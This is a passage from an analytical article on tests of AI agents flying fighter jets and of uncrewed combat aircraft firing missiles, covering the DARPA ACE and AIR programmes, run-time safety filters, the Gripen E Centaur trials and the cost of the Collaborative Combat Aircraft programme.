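Kendall's even fight and Falco's five straight wins involved different agents, pilots and safety rules, and nobody has published how the live fights were scored or whether the testers scored them at all. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't show that the agents lost much of their skill in moving from the simulator to a real aircraft.

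After he landed, Kendall said he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons, though he added that there would always be human oversight. His flight offered little evidence about whether the software could be trusted with that decision, because the agents manoeuvred for a position from which a missile or gun could hit, and the only aircraft they could attack was the opponent taking part in the test.

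### Training rules and quick changes

The ACE team did publish some of what it learned about safety. Dogfighting is dangerous even in practice, and Col. James Valpiani, the school's commandant, pointed to dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades. American pilots train under rules meant to reduce that danger. Valpiani said that to be trusted, an agent had to achieve the aim of the fight while following the same rules, though it could fly differently from a person and sometimes did.

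The agents did well by that standard. The Debrief reports that Valpiani said they had not broken the training rules. The safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. This was an improvement on 2020, when Falco broke those rules.

Twenty-one flights are too few to show that such software is safe by an airworthiness authority's standards. An agent that made a serious mistake on one flight in ten would still have about a one-in-nine chance of completing 21 flights without one. Under Air Force test guidance, a risk of one in ten is high, and a risk is negligible only at about one in ten million, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) by Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot. The agents also kept changing, so a clean flight by one version is weaker evidence that the next is safe. Valpiani acknowledged in Breaking Defense's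 *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) that there was no path yet to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

The tests also showed how quickly the team could make those changes. By Kohler's count, it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The team sometimes revised the flight control software within a day. Engineers could load a change from a laptop while the jet waited at the runway, and the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air. Valpiani called this a paradigm change for aviation, where software usually takes far longer to reach an aircraft. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin's engineers wrote and tested updates in hours when testing missile-evasion agents on the same jet.

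Search, who wants to make this work cheaper, says the process around the flights was much slower. Teams tested an agent first in software alone, then with the aircraft's hardware connected, and finally in the air. Planning took months and involved dozens of organisations, and training an agent for ACE could take years. A group from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took six months, which he counts as fast. To answer a new enemy tactic within days, an air force would need to shorten all of these steps, including the safety checks.

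DARPA also tried to measure how much pilots trusted the software. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers and managed a larger battle while an agent handled the close fight. Sensors recorded the pilots' physical responses. The idea was that a pilot who does not trust the software will keep watching it and have less attention for everything else.

### The gap between simulation and flight

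An agent learns in a simulator because it needs far more practice than it could get in a real aircraft. Hefron spoke of billions of simulated runs. But the agent learns the simulator's version of an F-16, including its errors, and a tactic that depends on an error will fail in the air. After the first flights in 2022, DARPA said that the agents had met no major problems but had shown "some differences" from simulation, which it did not specify.

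The early simulations did not include the airframe's limits, so an agent could, without penalty, overload the wings in turns that would have broken a real jet. The team had to add those limits before the live flights. The human pilots who lost to an agent in simulation knew what a real F-16 can withstand, which makes the agent's wins less impressive.

The second difference appeared in the air. Shield AI (2025), in *Autonomy for the World*, reports that its agent approached too aggressively for a gun shot, which made live engagements difficult. Test pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance from the target. Engineers added it to the agent's training, and the company says, without publishing figures, that both precision and safety improved at once.

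The X-62A narrowed the gap in how its agents controlled the aircraft. Lockheed's agent in 2020 had moved the simulated control surfaces directly, but the ACE agents used the equivalent of stick, rudder and throttle, and the jet's flight control computer worked out how to move the surfaces. An F-16 is unstable by design and will not return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance, so the computer makes many small corrections that an agent would otherwise have to learn. Until you fly, "it's all guesswork", Gray told the Associated Press. Engineers feed measurements from each flight back into the simulator so that the next version of the agent trains on a better copy of the aircraft.

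### A filter between the agent and the aircraft

Better training makes a dangerous command less likely but cannot rule it out. A run-time safety filter is separate software that overrides any command that would break a fixed limit, such as a minimum altitude. It works without any information about how the agent chose the command. F-16s already carry a system that predicts when the aircraft will hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. This system takes full control, which is right in an emergency but would interrupt a fight in which the aircraft repeatedly flies close to its limits.

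A newer method uses control barrier functions. Engineers choose a safety function h(x), where x is the state of the aircraft: its position, altitude, angles and so on. The function has to stay at or above zero. For a minimum altitude it is

h(x) = H − Hmin,

where H is the aircraft's altitude and Hmin is the floor. In the standard form of the method, the filter accepts only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

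Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designers choose. High above the floor, h is large and the aircraft may descend quickly. The permitted rate of descent shrinks as the aircraft gets lower and reaches zero at the floor. An aircraft that descends as fast as the condition allows approaches the floor but never crosses it.

With a floor of 18,700 feet and an α of 0.1 per second, a jet at 20,700 feet has an h of 2,000 feet and may descend at up to 200 feet per second. At a speed of 700 feet per second, or about 415 knots, that allows a dive of about 17 degrees. At 19,200 feet, h is 500 feet, and the limits fall to 50 feet per second and 4 degrees. A jet that followed the limit all the way down from 20,700 feet would be 736 feet above the floor after 10 seconds and 100 feet above it after 30. The rule of thumb that pilots gave Shield AI follows similar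 logic, with distance to the other aircraft in place of altitude. But the company put its rule into the agent's training, which encourages the agent to follow the rule, whereas a filter would enforce it.

The example assumes that a jet can change its dive angle instantly, but the stick controls how many g the aircraft pulls, and the flight path bends gradually. Suppose the jet is 600 feet above the floor and diving at 30 degrees at the same speed. Its h is still positive, but even in a steady 4 g pull-up it would lose about 665 feet before leveling off, so it would drop below the floor unless it pulled harder.

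In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) deal with this using a filter called Guardrails, which keeps a backup manoeuvre ready, in this case a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The filter repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began the turn now. The safety margin is the lowest value of h along the predicted path, provided the aircraft could also complete the turn. If the backup were the simple 4-g pull-up, a jet in the same dive 2,000 feet above the floor would have a margin of 1,335 feet.

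Checking how every possible command would change this margin takes too much computation for a model with as many variables as an aircraft's. Guardrails therefore does not apply the rate condition directly. It mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β × margin).

The share λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 when the margin is zero. The number β sets how early the filter starts to intervene. If β is 1/500 per foot, a margin of 500 feet gives a λ of 0.37. If the pilot then pushes the nose down, commanding 0.5 g, while the backup commands 4 g, the result is about 1.8 g. As the pilot steers away from the limit, the margin grows and the pilot regains control. Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft that starts inside the safe region will stay there, as long as it behaves like the model in their equations.

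### Fourteen test points with a human flying

They tested the filter on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024, in five flights with 14 planned test manoeuvres. A human pilot flew all of them, with instructions to try to break the limits. These included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a load between 0.2 and 4 g, and a geofence, a virtual boundary around a piece of airspace. In one test the pilot spent ten minutes trying repeatedly to get past the geofence and the floor. The filter kept the jet within both limits, even when it had to roll the jet in the opposite direction to the pilot's command.

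Singletary and colleagues report that every test point succeeded, although the jet exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g. Their model treats the response to a g command as a simple lag that never overshoots, but the real machinery is more complicated. This is a small, well-documented example of the gap between simulation and flight, and it occurred in the software meant to guard against such errors. A wider margin or a more detailed model could prevent the jet from exceeding the limits.

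The filter also began to intervene well above the floor, and the jet bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it. In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. These flaws would matter more in a dogfight than in a test, because a pilot or agent under attack may need the last few hundred feet of altitude and all of the aircraft's energy. A stronger filter would reduce the bouncing but take more control away from the pilot.

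Singletary heads a company that develops this technology for sale, so an independent trial would be useful. A trial with an agent in control would also be useful, because the 2024 flights could not show how an agent reacts when the aircraft stops following its commands. The method's mathematics is the same whether a person or software sends the commands, but an agent may react badly, especially if it never trained with the filter switched on.

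### Dangers outside the filter's limits

A filter protects only against dangers that engineers can write as a function of the aircraft's measurements, and choosing the wrong target is not one of them. An agent could shoot down an airliner while staying above the floor, inside the fence and below 4 g, and h would never fall below zero. Engineers could add a rule against firing at friendly or civilian aircraft, but the filter would need a way to identify those aircraft, which is the problem the rule was supposed to solve.

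The filter also depends on accurate measurements. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, an aircraft has to estimate its position from its own movements, and Search gives a typical drift of 0.8 nautical miles per hour or worse. After half an hour, a geofence could be off by 700 metres or more while the filter still reported no problem. The version that flew in 2024 also did not protect against collisions with other aircraft, though Singletary and colleagues suggest how to add that protection.

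Search lists four things that the X-62A leaves untested: real sensors, contested environments, non-cooperative adversaries and missions other than air combat. The first three are closely connected. In ACE's fights, the agent did not have to find its opponent, because the other aircraft sent the agent its data. The data amounted to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could produce megabits every second, some of it false. A radar warning receiver may report threats that are not there, and an infrared camera may lose a target against the sky. An enemy would also use jamming and would be very unlikely to broadcast its own position.

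Search was promoting his own cheap training program for exploring such problems, so he had reason to stress the limits of an expensive test jet. But his description of the ACE set-up is specific, and the Test Pilot School has since acted on the first item. In a later project called HAVE HEAT, agents used live infrared data to steer the X-62A towards an airborne target, according to the Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades*.

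## Fighting at long range with real sensors

In the X-62A's dogfights, the opposing aircraft transmitted its position to the agent. An enemy beyond visual range sends no such data, so each side has to use incomplete sensor data to estimate where the other is and what it is doing. A fighter's radar, for example, detects moving aircraft by the change in frequency of their echoes and filters out echoes that look like the ground's. An aircraft flying at right angles to the beam returns an echo much like the ground's, so it may disappear from the screen. Researchers call such a problem partially observable because the agent doesn't know the true state of the fight and has to act on an estimate built from earlier measurements.

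Identifying the other aircraft also takes time. If two fighters fly towards each other at 300 metres per second each, the gap shrinks by 600 metres every second. A pilot who spends ten seconds asking a radar aircraft about an unknown contact has let it come six kilometres closer.

### One engagement in round numbers

Suppose two equal fighters, Blue and Red, approach each other at those speeds. Each carries missiles that average 1,000 metres per second and can fly for 70 seconds, or 70 kilometres. If the target keeps coming, a missile closes on it at 1,300 metres per second and can hit it from up to 91 kilometres away. If the target turns round and runs at the moment of launch, the missile closes at only 700 metres per second and must be launched from within 49 kilometres. The fighters take 70 seconds to get from 91 kilometres apart to 49. Each side has to decide when to fire within those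 70 seconds, because a missile fired earlier can't reach the target and the target can't outrun one fired later.

Blue fires a missile at Red from 60 kilometres away. If Red flies straight on, the missile hits after 46 seconds. If Red turns away immediately, the missile would need 86 seconds to catch up, but it runs out of energy after 70. If Red turns away after t seconds, the missile is 60 − 1.3t kilometres behind it and can close only another 0.7 × (70 − t) kilometres, so Red escapes if it turns within about 18 seconds.

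Now suppose Red fired at the same moment as Blue. Most long-range missiles need updates from the launching aircraft until they are close enough to find the target with their own small radar. If Blue's missile can do that from 15 kilometres away, Blue has to keep tracking Red for 35 seconds, but it can outrun Red's missile only if it turns away in the first 18 seconds. Blue therefore can't both guide its missile for long enough and outrun Red's. If both pilots keep guiding, both will probably be hit, whereas if both turn away in time, both will probably survive with one missile fewer.

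These sums leave out the seconds a turn takes, the speed a real missile loses as it coasts, and the pilots' option to dive or turn only part of the way. Each pilot still makes only about four decisions that matter: when to fire, how long to guide the missile, when to turn away and whether to come back. That is far fewer than Falco made in its dogfights, where it acted about ten times a second, but being ten seconds late with one of them can lose the fight.

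### Training for a reward that comes late

Late rewards make these decisions hard to learn. With the discount factor of 0.99 per action that Lockheed Martin used in 2020, a hit 46 seconds after launch would be worth only 1 percent as much as an immediate one in training an agent that acts ten times a second, but 63 percent as much if the agent acts once a second. This is one reason to give long-range agents slower, coarser commands and leave the detailed flying to an autopilot. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024) describes an agent that flew a real L-29 jet trainer against a virtual adversary by setting only heading, speed and altitude.

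Developers also need opponents good enough for their agents to learn from. Helsing, a German defence company founded to build military AI, trains its Centaur agent by self-play, so each improvement in the agent also improves its opponent. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) reports an estimate by Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, that the version which flew in June 2025 had about 50 pilot-years of experience, gained in a few hours. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025) gives more than 500,000 simulated flight hours. The two figures roughly agree if a pilot-year means flying 24 hours a day for a year. By comparison, Banger, the F-16 pilot who lost to Falco, had a little over 2,000 hours.

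All of that experience comes from the simulator and includes its mistakes. The missile in BVR Gym is based on published estimates. If Red's missile in the example above could fly for 90 seconds instead of 70, Red could fire from 63 kilometres at a target that couldn't outrun it, while Blue would still have to wait until the distance fell to 49 kilometres. An agent trained on the wrong estimate would keep approaching when it should already have turned back. Self-play doesn't correct the error, because both copies of the agent train with the same missile.

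A simulated duel also has no bystanders, so the agent gets no practice at identification.

### Centaur on the Gripen E

Centaur first flew a real fighter in the spring of 2025, in a Swedish project called Beyond. Saab provided the aircraft, a Gripen E, and Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the work. Press accounts disagree about what happened, but Saab (2025) reports three flights, the first on 28 May and the third on 3 June. It mentions a real opponent, an older two-seat Gripen D, only for the third. Helsing (2025) gives the same two dates and says that a second Gripen, flown by a human, represented the enemy. The companies' accounts therefore indicate that Centaur fought a real aircraft on at least one flight.

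Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that the first two flights ran "via a simulator" and that on the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. The first statement may mean that the opponent was simulated, which would fit Saab's wording. The second conflicts with both companies' statements that the jet gave control to Centaur.

The pilot switched Centaur on, could take back control at any time, and fired when the agent gave him a cue. The missiles were simulated, according to *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), from the aviation site TWZ. This role made him a human in the loop, but the test did not show how well he would do that job in war, because he had nothing to identify and no reason to refuse a shot. He knew that the only target was a Swedish jet taking part in the exercise.

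The trial made more use of sensors than the X-62A's dogfights did. The Gripen E tracked its opponent with its own equipment, and an early-warning aircraft gave both sides additional targeting data. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and in some runs it cut off data from the command network to test how Centaur performed without it. Neither company mentions jamming or decoys. False data is harder for an agent to handle than missing data, because the agent can tell when data is missing.

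The Gripen D probably had some freedom to fight. Saab calls the scenarios dynamic, and an aircraft that served only as a target would probably not have needed help from an early-warning aircraft. But neither Saab nor Helsing says whether the Gripen D's pilot could evade and shoot back freely, and neither gives a score. The two companies also assessed the flights themselves. Saab owns 5 percent of Helsing, as Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* points out, so Saab had a financial interest in the agent's success.

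Helsing nevertheless claims that Centaur has "human-level capabilities to control aircraft during high complexity missions". Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer, went further, saying it was no longer "a given" that a pilot would beat an AI-supported opponent. He said some pilots still had a chance, but that this would change fast. Wandt, a test pilot, saw the agent at work when he flew one of the sorties, but he was also promoting his company's product. He may be right about simulated fights, but the claim about real ones needs support from a published flight result.

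*Project Beyond* (Nilsson, 2025), a set of slides on Saab's plan for the project by the head of its advanced programmes, credits Helsing with the ability to beat humans in simulation. A secondary goal of the plan is to find out whether an agent can beat a human at long range "for real".

Army Recognition reports that Wandt found the agent predictable. He said it used the aircraft's full range of speeds and turns without exceeding a limit or causing a disconnect, and sometimes feinted a missile shot before re-engaging. In the example with Blue and Red, a pilot who suspects a launch has 18 seconds to turn away, and if he turns away because of a feint, he gives up his own attack unnecessarily.

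The project's primary goal was speed, and the evidence for that is much better. Saab wanted to develop an agent in under six months and fly it in an ordinary production aircraft with no special computers. According to Peter Nilsson, the real work began in April 2025 and the jet took off with the agent eight weeks later. The Gripen E keeps flight-critical software separate from mission software, so engineers can change the mission software without recertifying the flight-critical software. The flights also did not have to stay on a military test range. Separating the software avoids the certification problem that Valpiani described in 2024, at least for test flights, because the certified software stays the same whatever agent is on board. It doesn't show how to certify the agent's decisions about when to attack or retreat.

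By November 2026, Saab had also flown its own agent on the Gripen E in long-range scenarios. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that the agent came from what Saab calls its AI Fighter Pilot Academy, a set of simulators and evaluation tools that the company can reuse for new tasks and aircraft. According to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*, Saab expects the technology to enter operational testing or use within months. Testing alone would fulfil that forecast, so it is weak evidence of how ready the agents are.

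### Twenty-seven intercepts of a T-38

The American HAVE HEAT trial, which the Test Pilot School flew at Edwards in April 2026, involved a simpler fight but demanded more of the agent's sensors. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared search and track system that detects aircraft by their heat. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the jet made 27 intercepts in eight flights under an agent's control. AIN's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-controlled Fighter Intercept* (2026) confirms that the target was a piloted T-38, a supersonic jet trainer.

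Infrared sensors send out no signal that could warn the target, radio jamming does not affect them, and they may find stealthy aircraft that radar misses. Their main weakness is that they measure only direction, while a radar can also get the range by timing its echo. A crew can estimate the range by comparing the target's direction from two places. If an aircraft moves two kilometres sideways while the target stays 40 kilometres away, the direction changes by about 3 degrees, and an error of 0.1 degrees in measuring that change would put the range estimate off by about 1.4 kilometres. A moving target makes the estimate harder. Lockheed Martin and the Air Force do not say how the agent got the range to its target, or whether the X-62A had another source for it.

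The earlier dogfights and the tests with simulated targets avoided all these problems. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* defends the use of simulated targets as a way to isolate one problem at a time. In HAVE HEAT, the agent no longer received artificially supplied target data, and it still flew the aircraft where it was supposed to go. This is good evidence that an agent can steer a fighter using imperfect measurements from its own sensor.

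The trial is much weaker evidence about combat. Lockheed Martin calls it a "closed-loop AI combat test", but each intercept ended when the X-62A reached "a tactical intercept position". Neither the company nor the Air Force describes a shot, even a simulated one, or says whether the T-38's pilot could maneuver to escape. If the T-38 held a steady course, the trial tested the sensor and the steering but none of the choices in the example with Blue and Red, where the opponent can fire back.

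The number 27 is also hard to interpret. It comes from Lockheed Martin, which supplied both the pod and the agent, and the company does not define a successful intercept or say how many attempts the agent made. The Air Force Test Center's own account gives neither a number nor a measure of success. The result would be impressive if the agent made 27 attempts, but if it made 50, it failed in almost half of them. Ron Fehlen of Lockheed Martin used the phrase "effectively and reliably", which the count cannot support without the number of attempts.

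It is also unclear how much of the sensing the agent did. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* credits the jet's AI with spotting and tracking other aircraft. Lockheed Martin describes a smaller role for the AI, saying that the pod tracked the T-38 and passed the data to the agent, which flew the X-62A. By that account, the agent chose a path towards a target that another system had already found. Neither the pod nor the agent had to work out whether the T-38 was hostile, because the testers had assigned it as the target.

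The speed of the preparations is easier to assess because both organisations describe it. Ground testing took no more than three months. At the same time, the school ran a second project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which put another company's agent into the X-62A and tested improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within their operators' limits. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that the Air Force next plans to add a radar, more computing power and modern networking. A radar would give the agent a target's range as well as its direction, but an enemy could jam it. A harder test than HAVE HEAT would therefore be to give the agent conflicting data from two sensors.

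### VENOM and the AIR programme

There is only one X-62A. Fighters normally work in groups, and a single test jet can't show how two or four agents would divide up targets or cover each other's retreat. The Air Force has therefore modified six more F-16s under a project called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model). Viper is the pilots' name for the F-16.

Engineers installed a kit that connects an AI agent to the F-16's flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. The pilot flips a switch to hand over control and flips it back to resume flying. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that ground tests and simulations date back to 2024, the modified jets began airworthiness flights in June 2026, and an agent first took control in July. The flights took place at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

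DARPA (2026) announced the milestone on 16 July and described the arrangement as "human-on-the-loop", while Smith calls it human-in-the-loop. Both terms refer here to flying the aircraft, with the pilot watching the agent and able to take over. Neither indicates who would approve an attack, since DARPA mentions no weapons, real or simulated.

For these first flights, DARPA also names no opponent and reports no result of a fight. It claims only that an agent controlled the jet. The claim is modest and probably sound, although it comes from the agency that runs the programme. The result matters because the aircraft came from the ordinary fleet. If the kit works on six F-16s, the Air Force could presumably fit it to others.

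The VENOM jets will be used for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), DARPA's successor to its ACE dogfighting programme. AIR focuses on fights beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. It aims to build models that predict such fights better and take less time to develop, and to test several agents in live flight, first in simple situations and later with more aircraft. DARPA eventually wants a human pilot to command a team of uncrewed aircraft.

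The first task addresses a weakness that every agent in this field shares. A dogfight depends mostly on aerodynamics, which engineers can measure in test flights and copy into a simulator. A long-range fight also depends on the enemy's missiles, sensors and jammers, which engineers can't measure the same way because they don't have access to them. Six F-16s can imitate some of these, and a human opponent who is free to cheat, hide and run would be a better test than any the agents have publicly faced. But the agents would still be training against a guess about the real enemy, even if more aircraft flew.

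Valpiani, who moved from the Test Pilot School to DARPA and ran AIR until July 2026, was more cautious than the companies. After seeing agents fly both the X-62A and the VENOM jets, he said that AI had "tremendous potential" to help people manage the complexity of long-range combat, but that "many hard questions remain" about how well it would perform and how far anyone could trust it in the confusion of war. AIR has not yet published the results that would answer those questions.

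## Uncrewed jets that fire missiles, and the American plan to buy a thousand

The X-62A, Gripen E and VENOM F-16 flights had a pilot in the cockpit, and any missiles were simulated. Since November 2025, four types of uncrewed jet have fired real missiles. The first was Kızılelma, from the Turkish drone maker Baykar.

Baykar began with a simulated shot in the autumn of 2025. One piloted F-16 flew in close formation with Kızılelma while another acted as the target. According to Baykar's account, relayed by the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, Kızılelma's radar detected the target at 48.2 kilometres and locked on. The radar passed the target's position and speed to a Gökdoğan missile under the wing. The missile stayed on the aircraft, and a simulation calculated the rest of the attack and recorded a direct hit.

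The radar and the data link were real, so the flight is good evidence that both worked. The hit is much weaker evidence, because it depends on how the simulation modelled the missile and on what the F-16 did after the launch. TRT World correctly describes the F-16 as a "highly manoeuvrable" type of aircraft, but does not report that this one tried to escape. The distance is also hard to interpret, since the testers may have placed the F-16 there.

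On 29 November 2025, Kızılelma fired a live Gökdoğan missile off Sinop, on the Black Sea coast, and hit a jet-powered target beyond visual range. Yaylali (2025), in *Turkey’s Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup*, attributes the news to Baykar and the Turkish defence ministry. Kızılelma found and tracked the target with its own radar while flying in formation with five F-16s. TRT World concluded that Kızılelma was the only uncrewed aircraft in the world with "verified air-to-air combat capability", but one hit on a target drone is far too little evidence for that claim. Neither account says how far away the target was, whether it turned, who gave the order to fire or how much of the flying the software did.

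### Australia's Ghost Bat

Nine days later, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120, the standard American radar-guided missile, over the Woomera range in South Australia. Boeing's Australian subsidiary builds the Ghost Bat. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirms that the missile destroyed its target, an uncrewed Phoenix Jet.

The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) reports that a piloted F/A-18F supplied the targeting data while people aboard an E-7A radar aircraft controlled the Ghost Bat. According to Militarnyi's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat UAV Carried Out its First Combat Launch of AIM-120*, the Ghost Bat adjusted its position and received permission from the E-7A before it fired. A human was therefore in the loop, but Boeing (2025) called the test an "autonomous weapon engagement", which could easily suggest that the jet had chosen to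 attack by itself.

Boeing had covered the earlier steps of the kill chain in a separate demonstration, where two Ghost Bats and an E-7A found and tracked a target without firing. Glen Ferguson, who runs the programme, told Defense News that the December shot covered engagement and assessment (*Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones*, 2026). Together the two demonstrations included every step, but in a fight the aircraft would have to complete them all in one flight, within minutes, while an enemy tried to interrupt them.

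A Ghost Bat has since dropped its first bomb, at a range in California. Newdick and Rogoway (2026) report in *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* that the jet flew itself to a release point while trying to limit its exposure to simulated threats. A Boeing operator on the ground then authorised the attack.

### The American shots at digital targets

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is developing uncrewed jets to fight alongside piloted fighters. It has two designs, the YFQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A Fury from Anduril, a defence technology company. The Y in each name marks the aircraft as a prototype.

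The Fury was the first to fire a missile. The U.S. Air Force announced on 15 July (*Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, 2026) that the jet had fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target", meaning there was no physical aircraft to hit. A spokesperson told Stassis (*Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026) that the missile was inert, which normally means it had no explosive warhead.

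TechNews' *進度扳回一城，Anduril YFQ-44A 成功實彈試射 AIM-120* (2026) reports a stronger claim by General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, who said the missile had locked on to its target and tracked it. The target was digital and reflected no radar waves, so the missile's own radar had nothing to find. The missile may have steered towards a position that the aircraft sent it, or the testers may have fed it artificial echoes. Either would fit Wilsbach's remark without testing whether the missile can find a real aircraft.

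Accounts also differ on how much the jet did. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* says that Lattice, Anduril's software, sought out the target, locked on and computed an intercept course. *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), from Primary Ignition, a site for investors, says that Lattice received the target data. The second version is more plausible because the jet's sensors could not have detected a target that existed only in a computer. Both articles say that a person gave the order to fire, and New Atlas adds that this person was on the ground. The Air Force says that a human operator will always make this decision, while the software carries out the steps around it.

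The Vengeance fired its AIM-120 in November 2026, also at a digital target. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* places the test at the China Lake range in California. The Fury carries its missiles outside, but the Vengeance has an internal bay, which reduces drag and makes the jet harder to detect by radar. Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) calls this the first shot by a CCA from such a bay. The test therefore added some evidence about the release, because the doors must open in the airflow and the missile must fall clear before its motor ignites.

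| Aircraft | Date of shot | Target | Source of target data | Who gave the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma | 29 November 2025 | Jet-powered drone, hit | Its own radar | Not disclosed |
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat | 8 December 2025 | Phoenix Jet drone, destroyed | A piloted F/A-18F | Someone aboard an E-7A |
| YFQ-44A Fury | July 2026 | Digital | Probably outside the jet | An operator on the ground |
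| YFQ-42A Vengeance | November 2026 | Digital | Not disclosed | A human operator, under programme rules |

Kızılelma's shot tested the most, because the jet used its own sensor and the missile had to hit a target. The Ghost Bat's shot tested the data links, the release and whether the missile could reach a real target. The American shots tested the data link and the release.

Piloted fighters go through the same stage of testing. In January 2022 the F-15EX, then the US Air Force's newest fighter, fired its first missile at a target drone. Defense News' *Eagle II gets its claws* (2022) reports that the crew found the drone with the jet's own sensors and tracked it. The Air Force followed the missile towards the drone, judged the test a success and ended the missile's flight early. The project manager said the shot would lead to "more complex missile shots". He treated it as a step in testing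 rather than a win in combat, and the uncrewed jets' shots are best read the same way.

None of these tests included an enemy pilot who was free to resist. Such a pilot could turn away in time to outrun the missile, fire back, jam the radar or approach from an unexpected direction. The tests also involved very few shots. Even if each missile had only a 50% chance of hitting, two shots at real targets would both hit a quarter of the time.

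### Production contracts and a crash

The Air Force ordered the aircraft before the missile tests. On 17 June 2026, a month before the Fury's shot, it gave both companies production contracts, four months ahead of schedule. Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink said these would help field more than 150 combat-capable jets by the end of the decade, according to The Tribune's *USAF awards production contracts for semi-autonomous collaborative combat aircraft*. In September, he set a target of 500 by 2032. The eventual goal is about 1,000, a figure from his predecessor, Frank Kendall, who assumed two uncrewed jets for each of 500 advanced fighters.

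The programme has moved quickly. General Atomics flew its prototype in August 2025, about 15 months after winning the development contract, and Anduril followed in October. Crewed fighters usually take many years to make a first flight.

On 6 April 2026 General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt. The company traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Ryan, in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. The centre of gravity affects how strongly the nose responds to the control surfaces, so an autopilot with the wrong value may move them too much or too little. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design for this jet. Flights stopped for safety reviews and software changes. The accident may explain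 why the Vengeance fired its missile four months after the Fury did, even though it had first flown two months before the Fury.

The fault lay in basic control of the aircraft, so we can learn little from the crash about whether an agent can fight. The crash does show a risk of moving fast with a new airframe and a new autopilot at once. Unlike the X-62A, the YFQ-42A had no safety pilot aboard to take over. The Air Force still ordered the production version ten weeks after the crash.

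### What one costs

The Air Force did not publish the value of the June contracts. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* cites an estimate of $4.5 billion for the first 150 aircraft, or $30 million each. That is about a third of the price of an F-35A, the Air Force's most numerous stealth fighter, which costs roughly $80 million to $100 million. The analysts based their estimate on the target price Kendall set when the programme began, so it does not confirm that the Air Force got that price.

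Development adds a lot to the price of each aircraft in a small fleet. Primary Ignition cites the same analysts' estimate that developing and buying the first batch will cost about $8.9 billion, or $59 million per aircraft. That average will fall if the Air Force buys hundreds more, because the development cost is mostly a one-time expense. A fair comparison with the F-35 would include that aircraft's development cost too. The uncrewed jet may cost less to run, since it has no pilot to keep in practice.

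Australia has an even more ambitious goal. It wants a Ghost Bat to cost a tenth as much as a piloted combat aircraft, which Boeing says it can achieve, and it is considering at least three uncrewed aircraft for every piloted one. Its latest order, for seven aircraft, is worth US$534 million, or about $76 million each. That is not the price of one jet, because the order includes the first example of a new version and, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025), the investment also pays for development work. But the order does show that the programme is still far from buying large numbers at a tenth of a fighter's price.

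The American target for 2032 also depends on a steep rise in spending. If the Air Force has 150 jets at the end of 2030 and wants 500 by the end of 2032, it needs 175 a year. Factories might be able to build that many, since Anduril says its line can already deliver up to 150 a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*. At $30 million each, 175 jets would cost $5.25 billion a year. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Air Force asked for $996.5 million to buy CCAs and $1.37 billion for further research and development. Congress would have to approve more than five times that purchase request in each of those two years.

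### One jet, several sets of software

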